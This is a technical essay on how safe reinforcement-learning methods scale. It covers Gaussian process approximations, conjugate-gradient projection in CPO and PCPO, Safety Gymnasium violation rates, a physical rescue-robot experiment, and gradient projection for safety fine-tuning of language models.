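Making predictions with an exact Gaussian process (GP) requires solving a linear system with one row and one column per data point. Computation grows with the cube of the number of points and memory with the square, so ten times the data takes a thousand times the computation and a hundred times the memory.

Polymenakos and colleagues trained SafePILCO's swimming robot on 625 data points, taken from about 3,000 interactions. They contrast this with a study comparing model-based methods, in which the low-data setting had 200,000 points. An exact GP on 200,000 points would take 33 million times as much computation as one on 625, and its covariance matrix alone would fill 320 gigabytes.

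Moment matching adds more computation. For each predicted step, it sums over every pair of data points, once for each variance and covariance of the next state. A state with eight variables has 36 variances and covariances, so predicting 15 steps of swimming from 625 points means summing about 210 million terms. The optimiser repeats this calculation for every candidate policy.

The amount of data needed also rises quickly with the number of variables. The swimmer's GP has ten inputs, eight for the state and two for the controls, and three values of each give 59,049 combinations. SafePILCO can work with 625 points because its policies visit only a small part of that space. Outside that part, its risk estimates depend mostly on the model's initial assumptions.

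### Sparse models and neural ensembles

A sparse GP summarises n data points using a smaller number m of chosen inputs, called inducing points. This reduces the work from about n³ to about nm². With 200,000 data points and 500 inducing points, the work falls by a factor of 160,000.

The safety bands discussed earlier apply to the exact mean and standard deviation, and a sparse GP changes both. The simplest version builds every function from kernels centred on the inducing points, so its uncertainty vanishes far from them. Suppose the earlier example, which has one observation at x = 0, also has its only inducing point there. At x = 3, the exact standard deviation is 1.0, but the sparse model gives 0.001. The estimated risk of an output above 1.5 falls from 7% to practically zero, even though the model has almost no information there. Other versions restore the missing variance, but a valid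 band still has to allow for the approximation error, as the 2026 work on trigonometric features does.

A neural ensemble gives up more of the theoretical guarantees. It trains several networks on the same data and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Training time grows roughly in proportion to the data, so millions of points are manageable. However, an ensemble has no kernel to define the norm limit B, so the bands derived from B do not apply. The networks can also agree on the same wrong answer. Even if each network were an independent draw from all the plausible models, a policy that was safe under all five members of an ensemble would rule out only a risk above 45%, at 95% confidence.

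### Projecting with an approximate Fisher matrix

Projection with the KL distance needs the Fisher matrix F, which has one row and one column for every policy parameter. A network with 60 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,024 units and two outputs has about 1.1 million parameters. Its Fisher matrix would have 1.2 trillion entries and fill five terabytes. CPO and PCPO avoid storing it by using the conjugate gradient method.

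This limits the computing time. The documentation of OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, gives timings for an older library on a navigation task. When the hidden layers grew from 64 to 1,024 units each, the time per epoch rose from 51 to 83 seconds for CPO and from 52 to 64 seconds for PPO-Lag, a Lagrangian version of PPO that doesn't use F.

Accuracy is harder to keep. After k iterations, the remaining error in the estimate of F⁻¹a is at most

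2 · ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))ᵏ

times the initial error, where κ is the ratio of F's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. If κ is 100, ten iterations guarantee an error of no more than 27%. If κ is 10,000, ten iterations guarantee nothing, and getting the error below 1% could take about 265. Implementations often add a small multiple of the identity to F, which lowers κ but slightly changes the distance that the projection uses.

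When PCPO approximates its projection with conjugate gradient, the correction can lower the predicted cost by the required amount but still break the guarantee by changing the policy too much. For example, suppose F is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, the cost gradient is a = (1, 1), and the predicted cost has to fall by 0.1. The exact projection moves the parameters by (−0.001, −0.099), a KL divergence of 0.005. After a single conjugate gradient iteration, the estimate of F⁻¹a still points along a, so the correction is (−0.05, −0.05). This also lowers the predicted cost by 0.1, but the KL divergence is 0.126, about 25 times as large.

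The approximate projection still satisfies the linear constraint. But PCPO's bound on the true cost assumes that projection cannot move the new policy further from a feasible old one, and the approximate projection can do so. The policy may then move to where the cost prediction is no longer reliable. Unlike CPO, PCPO does not check its step with a line search.

*SB-TRPO* avoids part of this problem. It describes solving for reward and cost jointly as numerically fragile when F is large or badly scaled, so it calculates the best step for each separately and takes a weighted average. If both steps are inside the trust region, so is any weighted average of them. Each step still comes from the conjugate gradient method, and the proof of local improvement assumes exact gradients.

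### Violations on the benchmark tasks

Most recent comparisons use Safety Gymnasium, a set of tasks in which simulated robots must reach goals, push boxes or run while avoiding hazards or staying below a speed limit. The newest results here come from *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (November 2026), which introduces a method called CCPO.

CCPO learns a score between 0 and 1 for the long-term risk from each state. When a step for more reward conflicts with a step for less risk, it removes from each the component that opposes the other. It then combines the two with weights that balance their sizes. PCRPO, a method from 2024, does much the same with the gradients of reward and cost, but with equal weights. The table gives the percentage of episodes that violated the constraint, followed by the average return, for four robots navigating to goals.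 The figures cover the last tenth of training, over five runs:

| Method | Point | Car | Doggo (four-legged) | Racecar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO | 4.9% / 23.7 | 0.5% / 28.6 | 0.3% / 25.1 | 4.5% / 13.9 |
| CPO | 50.2% / 22.4 | 46.9% / 12.7 | 4.8% / 25.7 | 26.1% / 17.7 |
| CUP | 41.1% / 21.0 | 16.5% / −1.4 | 2.1% / 17.5 | 15.2% / 4.0 |
| PCRPO | 42.8% / 22.0 | 11.9% / 24.9 | 16.8% / 8.8 | 6.6% / 15.2 |
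| PPO-Lag | 46.5% / 19.3 | 48.5% / 25.8 | 3.3% / 21.9 | 17.6% / 3.3 |

The methods can also perform poorly on small problems. The same researchers tested a braking car with only two state variables. CPO stopped safely from all 15 starting states, but its cost was on average 39% above the optimum, compared with 1% for CCPO. CUP failed to stop in time from at least one starting state.

*SteinGate* (2026) reports that, during the last fifth of training, CPO kept 26% of episodes within a cost limit of 25 on two goal tasks, and 58% and 78% on two circle tasks. Even a policy whose average cost was exactly at the limit would exceed it in half of its episodes if costs were spread evenly around that average, but CPO exceeded it in about three quarters of episodes on the goal tasks.

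SteinGate uses CPO's optimiser, but switches to reducing cost whenever the distribution of recent costs differs too much from a chosen safe distribution. About 99% of its episodes met the cost limit on all four tasks. Among the episodes that met the limit, its return was close to CPO's on the circle tasks but about half of CPO's on the goal tasks. CPO's optimiser can therefore produce much safer policies on these tasks, but with lower reward.

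A cost limit of zero is harder still to meet. On seven tasks in *SB-TRPO*, with up to 88 state variables and 20 million training steps, CPO completed between 77% and 100% of episodes without a violation. But it earned negative rewards on five of the tasks, because most of its updates went into reducing cost. CUP earned more reward than CPO on the two goal tasks but completed only 15% of their episodes without a violation. PCPO had a higher average cost than CPO on all seven tasks.

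The researchers behind these three comparisons were each promoting a new method, so the lead of that method may be somewhat flattering. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, introduced the suite itself and compared existing methods on 20 navigation tasks. These figures summarise their results, with cost as a multiple of the limit:

| Method | Tasks over the limit (of 20) | Average cost | Highest cost on one task |
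|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 12 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| PCPO | 11 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| CUP | 9 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| PPO-Lag | 6 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

On six simpler tasks with speed limits, CPO, PCPO and CUP always kept to the limit, while PPO-Lag exceeded it once. Ji had also worked on CUP, so the comparison was not completely independent, but CUP had the highest average cost of the four. Ji and colleagues found that PPO-Lag's costs varied more during training than CPO's, so its better final averages don't make it safer to train with.

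The ranking of PCPO and CPO depends on the test. Ji and colleagues found that PCPO had lower average cost and lower reward than CPO, and OmniSafe's *Case Study* found the same on four tasks. In *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021), PCPO stayed safe with three different robots, while CPO could fail on the harder tasks. *SB-TRPO* found the opposite, probably because its cost limit was zero and PCPO still begins each update with a step to increase reward.

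Results also depend on the implementation. Ji and colleagues ran three libraries' versions of CPO on a task where a car has to press buttons, and the average costs were 1.8, 3.3 and 3.7 times the limit.

These overshoots don't contradict the theorems for CPO and PCPO, whose bounds are very loose when the discount factor is close to 1.

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tests safe reinforcement learning on nine industrial planning tasks, including scheduling power stations, blending fuels and managing supply chains. The largest task has 4,280 observed quantities, and some tasks combine on/off decisions with continuous ones. Current algorithms handled some tasks but had fundamental difficulties with others. Many of the environments clip or repair an infeasible action before carrying it out, which causes the learner the same difficulty as a safety filter does.

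### A rescue robot and other physical machines

All of those results come from simulation. In *Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints* (2016), Pecka, Šalanský and colleagues taught a real search-and-rescue robot to drive over a wooden pallet. The robot moves on tracks and has movable flippers at the front and back. Its policy used only six parameters to set the flipper angles from the body's tilt and the height of the ground ahead.

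Instead of a single policy, the learner maintained a probability distribution over policies. After each round of trials, it gave each policy ω a new weight,

p(ω) ∝ q(ω) · exp((R(ω) + γS(ω))/η),

where q is the old distribution, R is the reward, and S is 1 for a safe run and 0 for an unsafe one. The program chose γ and η to limit the KL divergence from the old distribution and to keep the expected safety above a threshold. If γ/η is 2, for example, a safe policy gets about 7.4 times the weight of an unsafe one with the same reward. (The printed constraint limits the share of unsafe runs to δ, while the text calls δ the minimum share of safe ones. The reported results fit the text.)

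Pecka and colleagues judged safety with a physics simulator instead of a GP, because they thought it was difficult to guarantee anything about a model learned only from data. They required that the simulator never approve an unsafe policy, even if it might reject a safe one. They counted a run as unsafe if the robot tipped over, hit something hard or struck an object with a delicate part.

Most of the learning took place in the simulator, over 10 to 30 rounds of about 150 runs each. The threshold for expected safety was 0.8, but the learner was below it most of the time, so the bound on the probability of unwanted trials usually did not hold, even with six parameters. Pecka and colleagues explain that the set of safe policies had too complex a shape for their distributions to represent well. Without the constraint, however, expected safety fell almost to zero.

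As a second safeguard for the real robot, the program simulated every policy it drew and ran only those that the simulator classified as safe. The average reward was 0.73 in the first ten real runs and 0.85 in the next ten, compared with 0.80 in the simulator. Pecka and colleagues report that the learning process was safe. But twenty independent runs without an accident rule out only a risk above about 14% per run, so the case for safety depends mainly on the simulator. They estimated the simulator's masses and friction coefficients by hand, and they recommend testing several values of any important unknown quantity and keeping the worst result.

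The 2026 hardware experiments described earlier either tuned a few parameters on the machine itself or used neural networks that had finished learning in simulation. None of them tested whether a guarantee holds while a large network learns on a physical machine.

### Gradient projection in language models

Language models are far larger still. The Fisher matrix for a model with 7 billion parameters would have 49 billion billion entries. But projecting a gradient away from a few chosen directions is still feasible, because it takes only a few multiplications per parameter.

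CPO and PCPO adjust a step for reward so that it respects a safety limit. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, do the reverse. They start with a gradient that should make the model safer, and remove the part that might damage its general abilities:

1. Calculate the gradient of the model's loss on several small data sets, each covering an ability such as reasoning, coding or truthfulness.
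2. Convert these gradients into perpendicular unit vectors, which form the columns of a matrix U, and discard near-duplicates. Repeat this periodically as the model changes.
3. Replace each safety gradient g by g − U(Uᵀg).

This rule is Rosen's 1960 gradient projection, with the capability gradients as the binding constraints. If the only capability gradient is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (3, 4), the projected gradient is (0, 4). The rule removes even movement that would have improved the protected capabilities, whereas PCPO corrects a step only when it would break a limit.

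Sun and colleagues tested gradient projection on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, two open models from 2024. After the models were trained on example answers and then on preferences between answers, Qwen's average gain across the tests was 42.7% with projection and 34.0% without it. Llama's was 33.0% with projection and 19.7% without it. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) also projects the safety gradient to protect general abilities, but derives the protected directions from the base model's internal representations of general text.

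"Safe" here means scoring well on tests such as those of how a model responds to harmful requests. There is no cost limit h, so the bounds for CPO and PCPO do not apply, and the projection does not keep the rate of harmful answers from rising. It protects general abilities, but only locally. If a capability loss has a curvature of 1, a step of length 0.1 at right angles to its gradient still raises the loss by 0.005, and many such increases can add up. Sun and colleagues therefore claim no overall guarantee of safety or capability.

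Mismatched projections can also arise here. Language-model training often uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales each parameter's gradient separately. If Adam rescales the gradient after the projection, the resulting step is generally no longer perpendicular to the protected directions.

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) analyses a constraint closer to the known safe regions of Thomas and colleagues. It starts from a model with parameters θₛ, already trained to be safe, and keeps later training within a distance ε of them. A program could enforce this by projecting any point outside that ball back to

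θₛ + ε(θ − θₛ)/‖θ − θₛ‖.

If the safety loss changes by at most L per unit of distance inside the ball, later training can raise it by at most Lε. With L = 2 and ε = 0.1, the increase is at most 0.2.

This is a bound on safety itself, but it requires a valid L, which is hard to find even for a robot with only a few gains. The bound also covers only the chosen loss. A low average loss on test prompts gives little protection against someone who searches for a prompt that makes the model misbehave.

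### Measuring a guarantee at scale

Benchmark tables usually give the average cost at the end of training. To test whether a limit holds after every update, researchers would have to save copies of the policy throughout training and run each one many times. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 50, it takes 400 episodes to estimate a policy's average cost with a standard error of 2.5, a tenth of the usual limit of 25. Checking 50 policies would take 20,000 episodes, which is feasible in simulation. Researchers could then report how many of those policies exceeded the limit and by how much.

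For projection, they should also record the KL divergence of each complete update and the error in the estimate of F⁻¹a. They can check this estimate, v, by comparing Fv with a, which takes only one more multiplication. Repeating the test with networks of 10,000, 100,000 and a million parameters, using the same task and the same data per update, would show whether larger networks break the limit more often and whether inaccurate projections are the reason.

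Researchers could compare a sparse GP or neural ensemble with an exact GP on a few thousand data points, where the exact calculation is still practical. The test should use whole held-out episodes, including some near unsafe states, and count how often the real path leaves the predicted region at any step. If the approximation fails more often than the exact model, the extra failures come from the approximation. On larger data sets, where no exact model is available, researchers can compare the approximation's failure rate only with the rate implied by its confidence level.
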